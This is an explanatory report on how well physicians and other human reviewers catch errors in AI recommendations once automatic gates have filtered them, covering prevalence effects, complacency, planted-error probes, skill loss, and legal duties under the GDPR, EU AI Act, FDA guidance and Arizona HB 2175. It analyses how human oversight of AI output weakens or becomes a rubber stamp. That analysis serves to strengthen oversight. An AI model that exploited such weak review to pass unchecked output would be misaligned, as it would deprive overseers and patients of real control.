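None of these trials measured how many errors people catch after automatic gates have removed some. Qazi's, Schlicker's and Kahn's teams planted the wrong advice, and participants in the pathology experiment saw the image model's own estimates. The discharge papers come closest to normal use, but Yesil mentions no automatic checks between the model and the doctors.

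The catch rates can't be applied directly to the errors that remain after a gate, because the gate changes the mix of errors that people see. In the discharge trial, doctors without a gate faced 22 unsupported additions and 22 wrong expansions of abbreviations, and caught 24 of the 44 errors. The table uses these numbers for a rough calculation with two hypothetical gates. One compares each statement with the record and removes 20 of the unsupported additions. The other looks up abbreviations in the hospital's own list and removes 20 of the wrong expansions. The table assumes that doctors check just as carefully in every case.

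| | Errors that reach the doctors | Errors the doctors catch | Doctors' catch rate | Errors in the signed papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 44 | 24 | 55% | 20 |
| Gate for unsupported additions | 24 | About 8 | 32% | About 16 |
| Gate for abbreviations | 24 | About 19 | 77% | About 5 |

The abbreviation gate prevents about 15 errors from reaching the signed papers. The gate for unsupported additions prevents only about 4, because the doctors would have removed most of the errors it catches. A test without doctors would not show this difference, since each gate catches 20 errors. The doctors' catch rate falls to 32% with the gate for unsupported additions and rises to 77% with the abbreviation gate, although their reading habits haven't changed.

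Before choosing its next gate, a hospital should therefore find out which errors its physicians miss. The most useful gate may be one that catches dull, plausible mistakes, such as wrong abbreviations or units, even if invented facts seem more alarming.

The assumption that doctors check equally carefully is optimistic, because a doctor who knows that software has already checked the draft may read it less closely. The signed papers would then contain more errors than the table shows.

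Physicians can also miss errors for the same reason the gates do. If a physician catches 60% of ordinary errors, close to the estimate for the AI-trained physicians, and the 10 errors left by independent gates are of that kind, about 4 get past the physician. In the other version of the example, 50 of the 55 remaining errors come from the outdated dosing entry. If the physician looks up the dose in the same knowledge base, they find the same outdated entry and miss all 50. They catch 3 of the other 5, so 52 wrong recommendations reach patients.

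## What makes operators catch more errors, or fewer?

In the running example, 100 of the assistant's 1,000 recommendations are wrong before any gate checks them. If the gates work independently, 10 of the remaining 782 are wrong, or 1.3%. A physician who spends three minutes on each recommendation would see an error about every half-hour without gates and about every four hours with them. Physicians may find it hard to keep checking carefully when nearly every recommendation is right, so good gates could make the physician's check worse.

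### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) studied this with simulated baggage screening. The share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

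Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which participants missed 30% of the cancers during clinical work, but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A physician might therefore catch the assistant's usual mistakes and miss a kind that occurs once in a thousand recommendations.

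The largest synthesis so far is Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separates two things that can lower a catch rate. One is sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from everything else. The other is the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before reporting a target. If H is the share of wrong recommendations that an operator rejects, F is the share of correct ones the operator rejects, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

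sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (their criterion rose by 1.80 standard deviations on average), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not change consistently. The 1.80 average is probably too high, because small studies found the largest shifts and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

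Raising the criterion also reduces needless rejections. Suppose a physician catches 70% of wrong recommendations and rejects 9% of correct ones. If the criterion rises until the physician catches only 30% of wrong recommendations, and sensitivity stays the same, the physician rejects just 0.8% of correct ones. Among the 782 recommendations, missed errors rise from 3 to 7, but needless rejections fall from about 69 to 6 or 7. The change is worthwhile unless a missed error is at least 16 times as bad as a needless rejection. The earlier example treated a missed error as 10 times as bad, so the hospital would be better off with the less suspicious physician.

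Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tested 60 people, with targets in either 10% or 50% of the searches. If a physician misses an error because their mind has wandered, rather than because they are applying a stricter standard of evidence, a break might help more than a reminder about the consequences of errors. Most of this research uses pictures, so it is uncertain how far it applies to someone checking a dose against a patient's record.

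### Complacency with a reliable system

The prevalence effect occurs even when people work without automation. Complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less because it is usually right. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises a review in the journal *Human Factors*, which found that complacency involves paying less attention to whatever has been handed over to a machine.

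*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a more accurate system makes people worse at catching its errors. Online participants looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and a simulated AI drew a box around the shape it supposedly identified as the T. In the main experiment, each of 208 people worked with a version that was right between 50% and 95% of the time.

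People did better overall with a more accurate AI, but they got worse at catching one kind of error, a box drawn around the wrong shape when the image contained no T. This error is easy to catch by looking inside the box, and nearly everybody caught it when the AI was often wrong. People using the 95% accurate AI caught significantly fewer of these errors than people using the 50% accurate AI, though each person using the 95% accurate AI saw only two of them. A follow-up with 587 people and AI accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% found a trend in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. These experiments therefore provide modest evidence of complacency.

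The same study has a clearer result on errors of omission. People working without the AI found about 74% of the Ts. People using the AI were less likely than the unaided group to find a T that the AI had failed to mark, apparently because the missing box led them to search less thoroughly. This was true even though the AI users in this experiment all had a qualification for consistently good work, which the unaided group did not need.

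### What the gates and the physician achieve together

Suppose the physician catches 70% of errors without gates but only 30%, a pessimistic guess, once the gates have made errors rare. Without gates, 30 of the 100 errors get through. With gates, only 10 errors reach the physician, and 7 get through, compared with 3 if the physician stays as watchful as before. Lower vigilance lets in 4 more errors, but the gates still reduce the total from 30 to 7.

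If g is the share of errors that pass the gates, c the physician's catch rate without gates and c′ the catch rate with them, the gates reduce the number of wrong recommendations that the physician accepts when

g × (1 − c′) < 1 − c

Suppose a gate lets through 10% of errors (g) and a physician working without it catches 70% (c). Out of 100 errors, the physician would accept 30 without the gate, but only 10 with it, even after they stop checking altogether. In general, gates can't increase the number of accepted errors if they catch a larger share than the physician would have caught alone.

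The result depends on the gates being independent. If half of the errors come from the outdated dosing entry, 55 reach the physician, and a physician who catches 30% of them lets about 39 through, more than the 30 without gates. The physician needs to catch at least 45% to break even. But a fall to 30% is less likely here, since errors make up 6.7% of what the physician sees instead of 1.3%. If the physician looks up doses in the same outdated entry, nobody catches the 50 dosing errors with or without gates, and the gates reduce the total that gets through from 65 to about 54.

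The calculation also leaves out the mistakes a physician may make when he or she has to choose a treatment alone, because a gate blocked the recommendation or the physician rejected it. The table adds these mistakes, using the rejection rates from the signal-detection example.

| | Wrong recommendations accepted | Cases the physician decides alone | Total errors if 10% of those decisions are wrong | Total errors if 30% are wrong |
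|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates, 70% catch rate | 30 | 151 | 45 | 75 |
| Gates, 70% catch rate | 3 | 294 | 32 | 91 |
| Gates, 30% catch rate | 7 | 228 | 30 | 75 |

If physicians working alone are wrong 10% of the time, the gates clearly help. If they are wrong 30% of the time, the gates don't help the less watchful physician, and they do harm with the more watchful one, who rejects many correct recommendations and replaces some with worse choices. The value of the gates therefore depends on how well physicians do without the assistant, perhaps more than on how carefully they read its recommendations.

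### Deciding before seeing the advice

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice did not help in the heart-sound trial. However, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites two papers in which people who decided first relied less on wrong advice. It calls this evidence preliminary.

Deciding before seeing the advice might also help with omissions, which the heart-sound trial didn't test. A physician who has to write down a dose before seeing the proposal needs the kidney result, and so would probably notice that the field is empty. This takes longer, because the physician does the whole task and then also reads the advice.

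### Telling physicians how far to trust each answer

The team that ran the trial with 44 AI-trained physicians has since tested a remedy, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026). The team gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases and let them consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

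As a nudge, half of the physicians also saw a message reporting how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and a rating of the recommendation for each case. The rating, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light, was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. That difference is an average over all six cases, so if the nudge had no effect when the recommendations were sound, the gain on the three cases with flawed recommendations was about 15 points. In the team's earlier trial, adding errors to three of six recommendations had lowered the average score by 14.0 points, so the nudge may have recovered roughly half of such a loss. The comparison is rough because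 the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

This trial is also the closest test of a trust score like the one HOMEPOT displays. It suggests that a score can help, but the physicians got the rating and the benchmark message together, so the effect of the rating alone is unknown. The trial's rating also estimated whether the recommendation was right, while HOMEPOT's score describes the condition of the data.

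That difference matters a great deal for residual errors. A score based on the gates' results would be at its highest for all 10 errors that reach the physician, because each has passed every gate. It could warn the physician only about recommendations that failed a gate but were shown anyway, as happens in HOMEPOT.

A rating from other models can do better because it adds a new judgement, but those models share some mistakes with the assistant and with each other. Three models are worth about 1.7 independent ones at the correlation of 0.39 that one study of judges measured. When all three make the same mistake as the assistant, the green light gives the physician another reason to sign. A hospital considering a trust score could compare how many planted errors are caught by three groups of physicians: those who see no score, those who see a score based on the gates, and those who see a score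 from an independent check.

There is also some evidence that simple warnings help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were told that the AI could make mistakes later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't told. The warning may have affected what people reported as well as what they noticed. Matzen and colleagues found a related pattern among people who used the AI that was right half the time. Those who later estimated its accuracy correctly had given the right answer in 85% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 67% for those who overestimated its accuracy. The second group may have missed more errors because they trusted the AI too much, or they may have rated it highly because they hadn't noticed its errors.

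Instructions to watch for a particular problem had mixed results. Matzen and colleagues told some participants that images with a T mattered most, and told others that images without one did. Which instruction people received had little effect on how often they caught a misplaced box. Emphasising images without a T did help people find the Ts that the AI had missed, probably because they searched unmarked images more thoroughly.

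### Explanations and visible evidence

Explanations can help operators spot a mistake, but they can also make it more convincing. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried giving people the case against an answer as well as the case for it. They recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from an early version of GPT-4, which got 75% of the questions right. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely. They did better on the questions that the model got wrong, but not overall.

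In a second study, participants read the model's long answers and could look for evidence online. Searching made them more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Some also received guidance from the model on how to check its claims, but this didn't help overall either. People who look for evidence about a proposal they have already read may mostly notice what supports it.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment that had found more encouraging results for people working with a model. They concluded that the participants had probably succeeded partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. This fits the results for the discharge papers, where the doctors had met the patients. It also suggests that people will correct fewer errors this way as models learn more, except where they have information the model never receives, such as what a patient mentioned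 at the bedside.

Showing several options has a similar limit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. When people saw the AI's two leading answers, they did much better on the 46 questions it had answered correctly, but hardly any better on the 76 it had got wrong. When a system passes its least certain cases to a person along with its best guesses, the person may therefore be of little help in correcting its errors.

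For the hospital's assistant, the most useful explanation may be very short. An operator can check a line beside the dose that reads "Kidney function: no value on record" in a second, but would need minutes to check three paragraphs on the choice of antibiotic, which may never mention the kidneys. The studies above all tested longer explanations or whole answers, so the short line would need its own trial.

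### The effort of making a correction

If rejecting a proposal takes much more work than accepting it, a busy person has a reason to accept. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested this with 2,784 people who checked labels that an AI had assigned to tables of emissions data. Some participants only had to mark a label as wrong, while others also had to supply the right one.

The people who had to supply a correction left more of the AI's errors in place but also changed fewer labels that were already right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The extra effort therefore worked much like a higher threshold for changing any label, right or wrong.

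If a hospital gave physicians a one-click "reject" button, they would probably stop more bad prescriptions, but also more good ones. That seems worthwhile if a missed error is much worse than a needless rejection, even though overall accuracy may fall. Asking for a reason would discourage careless rejections, and the hospital could ask after the physician has stopped the order, so that giving one doesn't make rejecting harder.

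The experiment also found that people with a more negative attitude to AI corrected more of its errors. They also changed more correct labels, but were more accurate overall. The accuracy of the first three labels people saw made no difference to how they treated the next seven. Seeing a few accurate labels evidently did not make people complacent, though seeing them for months might.

In Spatola's experiments, people who used systems that gave direct answers, rather than helping them think a problem through, came to rely on the systems more over time. This reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors when the systems later gave wrong guidance.

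### Planting errors on purpose

If people overlook errors because errors are rare, a hospital could plant test errors among the AI system's recommendations. Airports already do something similar. Software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that the item was a test.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for letters that appeared in only a small share of the images. Mixing in extra images with a known target, and giving feedback after each, helped them find more of the real targets. In one experiment, the share they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

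But when students had to look for both a T and an O, planting images that contained only one of them did not make students better at finding the other. Planting tenfold overdoses might therefore not help operators notice missing kidney results. The planted errors have to resemble the real ones, which is difficult when nobody has noticed the real ones.

Other attempts to help operators catch more errors have been less successful. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram.

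Planting errors also takes a lot of time. To bring the error rate among the 782 recommendations back up to 10%, the hospital would have to add about 76 false ones, which would take nearly four hours to check at three minutes each. If the physician's catch rate rose by the same 7.6 percentage points as the students', the physician would catch, on average, less than one more of the 10 real errors. Planted errors may still be useful in smaller numbers, because the hospital can use them to measure its physicians' catch rate. If a physician signed a planted prescription, the software would have to cancel it before it reached the pharmacy.

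Caruso and colleagues found that the prevalence effect was stronger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which may teach people to expect nothing. Becker's students got feedback only on the planted images, all of which contained a target. A hospital would do better to tell physicians about the errors they missed than about each correct approval.

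### Limits on workload

A physician who gives each of the 782 recommendations three minutes needs about 39 hours. If the hospital allows only 13, the physician has one minute for each and will probably catch fewer errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants reported checking less when they were short of time, when little was at stake or when they trusted the AI. One described being "more mindless" when rushing.

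Recchia and colleagues cite a 2017 review which found that high mental load worsens automation bias. The pathology experiment is a partial exception, since its countdown did not make participants abandon correct answers more often.

This evidence only indirectly supports limiting the number of recommendations a physician handles in a shift, because none of these studies tested such a limit. A hospital may also catch more errors by reallocating checking time than by adding more of it. People already check less when they think little is at stake, which is sensible if they judge the stakes correctly. But a prescription that looks routine can be dangerous when the patient's kidney function is missing from the record.

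### When the assistant sometimes abstains

When an AI abstains, people have less advice to check, and this could also change how they treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this, with hypotheses and methods fixed before the data were collected. The analysis covered 455 people, who made eight decisions about personal finance.

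Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice, and could then change their choice. One group got advice every time. The other group saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. These participants were told beforehand that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, but the software picked the two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice that differed from their first choice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

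| Participants | Switched when the AI always advised | Switched when the AI had sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financially expert (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between self-rated experts and non-experts was statistically significant, but the fall among non-experts alone was not. The researchers link the rise among self-rated experts to a lighter mental burden, because confident people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own opinion. When the AI always gave advice, the self-rated experts became less receptive as the experiment went on, even though the advice was always good.

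The AI in this experiment never gave bad advice, so the results don't show whether physicians would catch its errors. The higher acceptance among self-rated experts could therefore be good or bad in a hospital. If confident physicians switched to wrong advice at the rates seen here, those who started with the right answer would keep it 62% of the time with an assistant that always advises and 47% of the time with one that sometimes abstains. But people may be harder to persuade when the advice is wrong, and an assistant that abstains at the right moments would give less wrong advice. An experiment that included some wrong advice could measure both effects.

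### Loss of skill

A complacent physician misses errors they could have found because they don't look for them, while one who has lost the skill, or never learned it, may look carefully and still miss them. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the same thing is happening with AI agents. They cite studies of weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance and loss of skill among people who use AI for long periods. They are especially concerned about learners, who may never develop the judgement they need to supervise the system. Experienced people are also vulnerable when they work slightly outside their expertise, for example when a software developer uses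 an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. This position paper relies on other people's studies, and some of the evidence it cites is preliminary or self-reported.

Most of the experiments described so far are too short to detect a loss of skill. The physicians in the first ChatGPT trial had 75 minutes, and the financial decisions took about 15 minutes. If a hospital's physicians accept the assistant's doses for three years, their skill could decline in a way that no trial of this length would reveal.

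Operators' skill also matters in the cases they decide on their own. In the example with gates and a 30% catch rate, physicians decide 228 of the 1,000 cases alone, because a gate blocked the recommendation or the physician rejected it. If years with the assistant raised their error rate in those cases from 10% to 30%, total errors would rise from 30 to 75, even if the assistant and the gates stayed the same. These cases may also be harder than average, since gates often block recommendations because data are missing or contradictory.

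Mitchell and colleagues suggest staff rotation, training people to recognise signs of fatigue, and procedures that preserve professional skills. In the hospital, physicians could handle a random tenth of their cases without the assistant. This would keep them in practice, and comparing their results from year to year would show whether their unaided judgement was getting worse. These patients would go without the assistant's help, so the hospital would need to leave out cases where that help clearly matters.

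## When does the law treat a recommendation as a decision?

In the example with gates, the less watchful physician accepts about 773 of the 782 recommendations, or 99%. The assistant still only recommends, but a court may ask how much the physician contributes to the decision by signing it.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on whether a company can avoid this rule by producing only a score and leaving the decision to somebody else.

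SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, if that decision rests solely on automated processing, and if its effects are serious enough. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include a calculated score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the effects, the referring German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU concluded that where a score plays such a "determining role", producing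 it is itself an automated decision. On this reasoning, the score is still an automated decision even if a bank employee later signs the refusal.

The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it reached the score, and the bank usually couldn't explain it.

Automated decisions of this kind are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. Decisions that use health data also need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

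The CJEU relied on the German court's account of how strongly lenders draw on the score, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. Different evidence could therefore lead to a different result, and the judgment sets no percentage at which advice becomes a decision. The case also involved three parties (the loan applicant, the lender and SCHUFA). A hospital that builds and runs its own antibiotic assistant can explain the recommendations itself, so the argument about a gap in legal protection is weaker. If an outside company runs the assistant and keeps its logic secret, the situation looks much more like SCHUFA's.

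How often people follow the advice is an ambiguous measure of how carefully they review it. A physician who rejected 7 of the 10 wrong recommendations and none of the correct ones would accept 775 of the 782, or 99.1%, while one who signed everything unread would accept 100%. A court that saw only these two figures could hardly tell which physician was careful.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates how a system is designed as well as how it is used. *Article 14* (European Commission, consolidated text from July 2026) requires high-risk systems to let the people who oversee them understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system provides recommendations for human decisions.

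The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each of them missed 40% of false matches independently, both would miss only 16%, but two people looking at the same blurred image may well make the same mistake. The two-person rule also has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty. The exception applies if EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

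Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. It binds the provider, which develops the system. But the deployer, such as a hospital, controls the workload, the training and much of the working environment, all of which affect the bias. Another article of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary skills, but not to make them aware of automation bias.

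A provider might also treat the duty as one of giving notice, adding a line about automation bias to the manual and changing nothing on the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier think the article should instead require measures that make the bias less likely. They concede that enforcement would be difficult, because a single bad approval doesn't prove bias and for many decisions nobody knows what the right answer was. Providers might even encourage overseers to reject too many recommendations, leaving deployers and the people affected to bear the consequences.

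These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, after delays to the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements that companies need in order to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, which replace the general deadline of 2 August 2026:

| High-risk system | New date |
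|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

According to the National Law Review, credit assessment belongs to the first group and medical devices to the second. If the antibiotic assistant counts as a high-risk medical device, its overseers won't have the protections in Article 14 until August 2028, although Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

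### When advice to a clinician falls outside US device rules

In the United States, much depends on whether the software is a medical device. A 2016 law excludes decision-support software from that category if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a 6 January version. The guidance is not binding, but the criteria are part of the statute.

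| The software must | The antibiotic assistant |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors | Passes if it reads a finished kidney result, but not if it processes the laboratory instrument's raw signal |
| Display or analyse medical information | Can use the patient's record and established guidelines |
| Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | Passes if it lists suitable antibiotics, but not if it gives one specific drug |
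| Enable the professional to review the basis of the advice independently | Depends on what the physician can see, and on whether there is time to look |

The records of the 20 similar patients may not meet the second criterion. They are a handful of the hospital's own records, and the FDA expects general medical information to be independently validated and supported by evidence.

The third criterion matters most for a system that proposes a single answer. The FDA regards a specific treatment output as a directive or close to one, so the software fails the criterion and is a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the same program also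 analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA would regulate it.

The guidance gives examples of this policy but no procedure for establishing that only one option is appropriate. Many infections have several appropriate options, and the number can depend on a missing value. If two drugs suit a patient with healthy kidneys but only one suits a patient with weak kidneys, an assistant without the kidney result can't determine whether both drugs are suitable. A developer could list both, which would fit the third criterion better. But this might not help the physician catch more errors, since people who saw an AI's two leading answers hardly improved on the questions it had got wrong.

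The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing the intended users and patients, the required inputs, and how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also show relevant unknowns, including missing or corrupted data. A line such as "Kidney function: no value on record" is close to what the agency recommends, while an assistant that assumed healthy kidneys without saying so would have a weak case for meeting the criterion.

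The FDA treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a medical device because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives the example of software that raises an alarm when it detects sepsis. An assistant intended for patients who are rapidly getting worse would probably be a device too, even if the same assistant could escape regulation when intended for routine infections.

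The test depends on what the software is intended to let physicians do. If it gives them everything they need to review its advice, it doesn't become a medical device just because a physician signs off on the advice after two seconds.

### Arizona's rule on insurance denials

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to individually review a denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The requirement covers claims for payment and direct denials of prior authorisation, the approval that an insurer may require before treatment. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

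The law does not mention AI, but the phrase "any other source" includes software, as it would a nurse or an outside contractor. Approvals need no such review, and neither do denials for other reasons, such as a lapsed policy.

An earlier House version, also published by the Arizona Legislature, banned the use of AI to deny claims that involve medical judgement and made denying a claim without individual review an act of unprofessional conduct. The final law contains neither provision. The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* describes the final law as prohibiting AI from being the final decision-maker. That reading is reasonable for the denials the law covers, but an insurer can still have AI recommend every one of them.

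A medical director who denied a treatment already had to sign the written denial, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. HB 2175 adds a duty to review the case before signing.

### A signature and a review

The difference matters most when there are many cases. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes a large insurer where AI may generate thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the complex cases, scan the rest for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records a name and a time. Knight wrote the article for CureIS Healthcare, a vendor that may have an interest in selling better systems, and it doesn't document what any named insurer did. Fox News reports allegations that some insurers used computer systems to reject claims, but these don't show how common the practice is.

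Batch approval is tempting when software proposes more denials than a person has time to review. If software proposed 3,000 medical-necessity denials a day, a hypothetical number, one medical director working eight hours would have 9.6 seconds for each, hardly enough to open the patient's record. Spending five minutes on each would take 250 hours, or more than 31 working days for every day of claims.

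Approving a batch of denials at once would seem to violate Arizona's HB 2175, which requires an individual review of each denial. But the log could still show one name and one time for each case, just as it would after individual reviews. According to Knight, an insurer has to be able to prove who decided a case, what they knew at the time and how the rules led to the result, but the text of HB 2175 contains no such duty. It also doesn't define an individual review or set a minimum time for one, so a director who looks briefly at one other document could claim not to have relied "solely" on the software.

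Knight also argues that insurers should be able to reconstruct the data, rules and recommendation as they stood at the time of the decision. This would help a patient who challenges a denial months later, after the rules have changed. The reconstruction would show what the reviewer could have read, but not whether they read it.

### What each rule asks for

| Rule | Is a person's presence enough? | Must the person be able to judge? | Must anyone prove that the person judged? |
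|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, if the automated output plays a determining role | Not spelled out | No specific proof, but the company must be able to demonstrate that its processing is lawful |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | Yes, this is the main requirement | No, though biometric matches need two separate confirmations |
| FDA guidance | No | Yes, the software must make independent review possible | No |
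| Arizona HB 2175 | No | Yes, and the director must actually use independent judgement | The text requires no record of it |

Under all four, having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. Arizona goes furthest in requiring human judgement, but the GDPR may put more pressure on an organisation to produce evidence. A company that says its staff make the real decision has to be ready to support that claim.

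Ordinary records rarely provide good evidence that a person actually reviewed a recommendation. A signature shows only that someone clicked a button, and a written reason is not much better when a language model can draft one for every denial. Records of which documents the reviewer opened, and for how long, would at least expose the 9.6-second review. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would be more informative, but none of the four rules requires it.

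### The case for and against relying on human review

A human reviewer can know things that the system doesn't. A physician may have examined the patient, and a person who has the right to be heard can tell a reviewer that the record is wrong. People can also question the reviewer afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers might also prefer human oversight, even if it sometimes adds mistakes, because it keeps power over decisions away from machines.

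Review can also help people without catching many errors. Arizona requires it only for denials, so each denial now takes some of a doctor's time, which gives an insurer that obeys the law a reason to drop doubtful denials before they reach the medical director. The added work could also leave patients waiting longer for an answer if the insurer hires too few reviewers.

The main objection to a legal duty to review is that people often miss the errors they are supposed to catch, as the experiments on operators showed. The duty doesn't give reviewers more time or a second source of information. It may also make a poor system easier to defend, because the organisation can point to the person who signed. That person then takes the blame for a recommendation they had ten seconds to assess, while the people who chose the software and set the workload avoid it.

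This objection is much stronger for the claims queue than for the hospital ward. Knight makes a similar distinction: clinicians usually face fewer recommendations and can examine each in detail, whereas insurers process huge numbers of them. A rule that treats both as "human review" gives the same legal weight to a physician who has just examined the patient and to a medical director who has seen only the software's summary.
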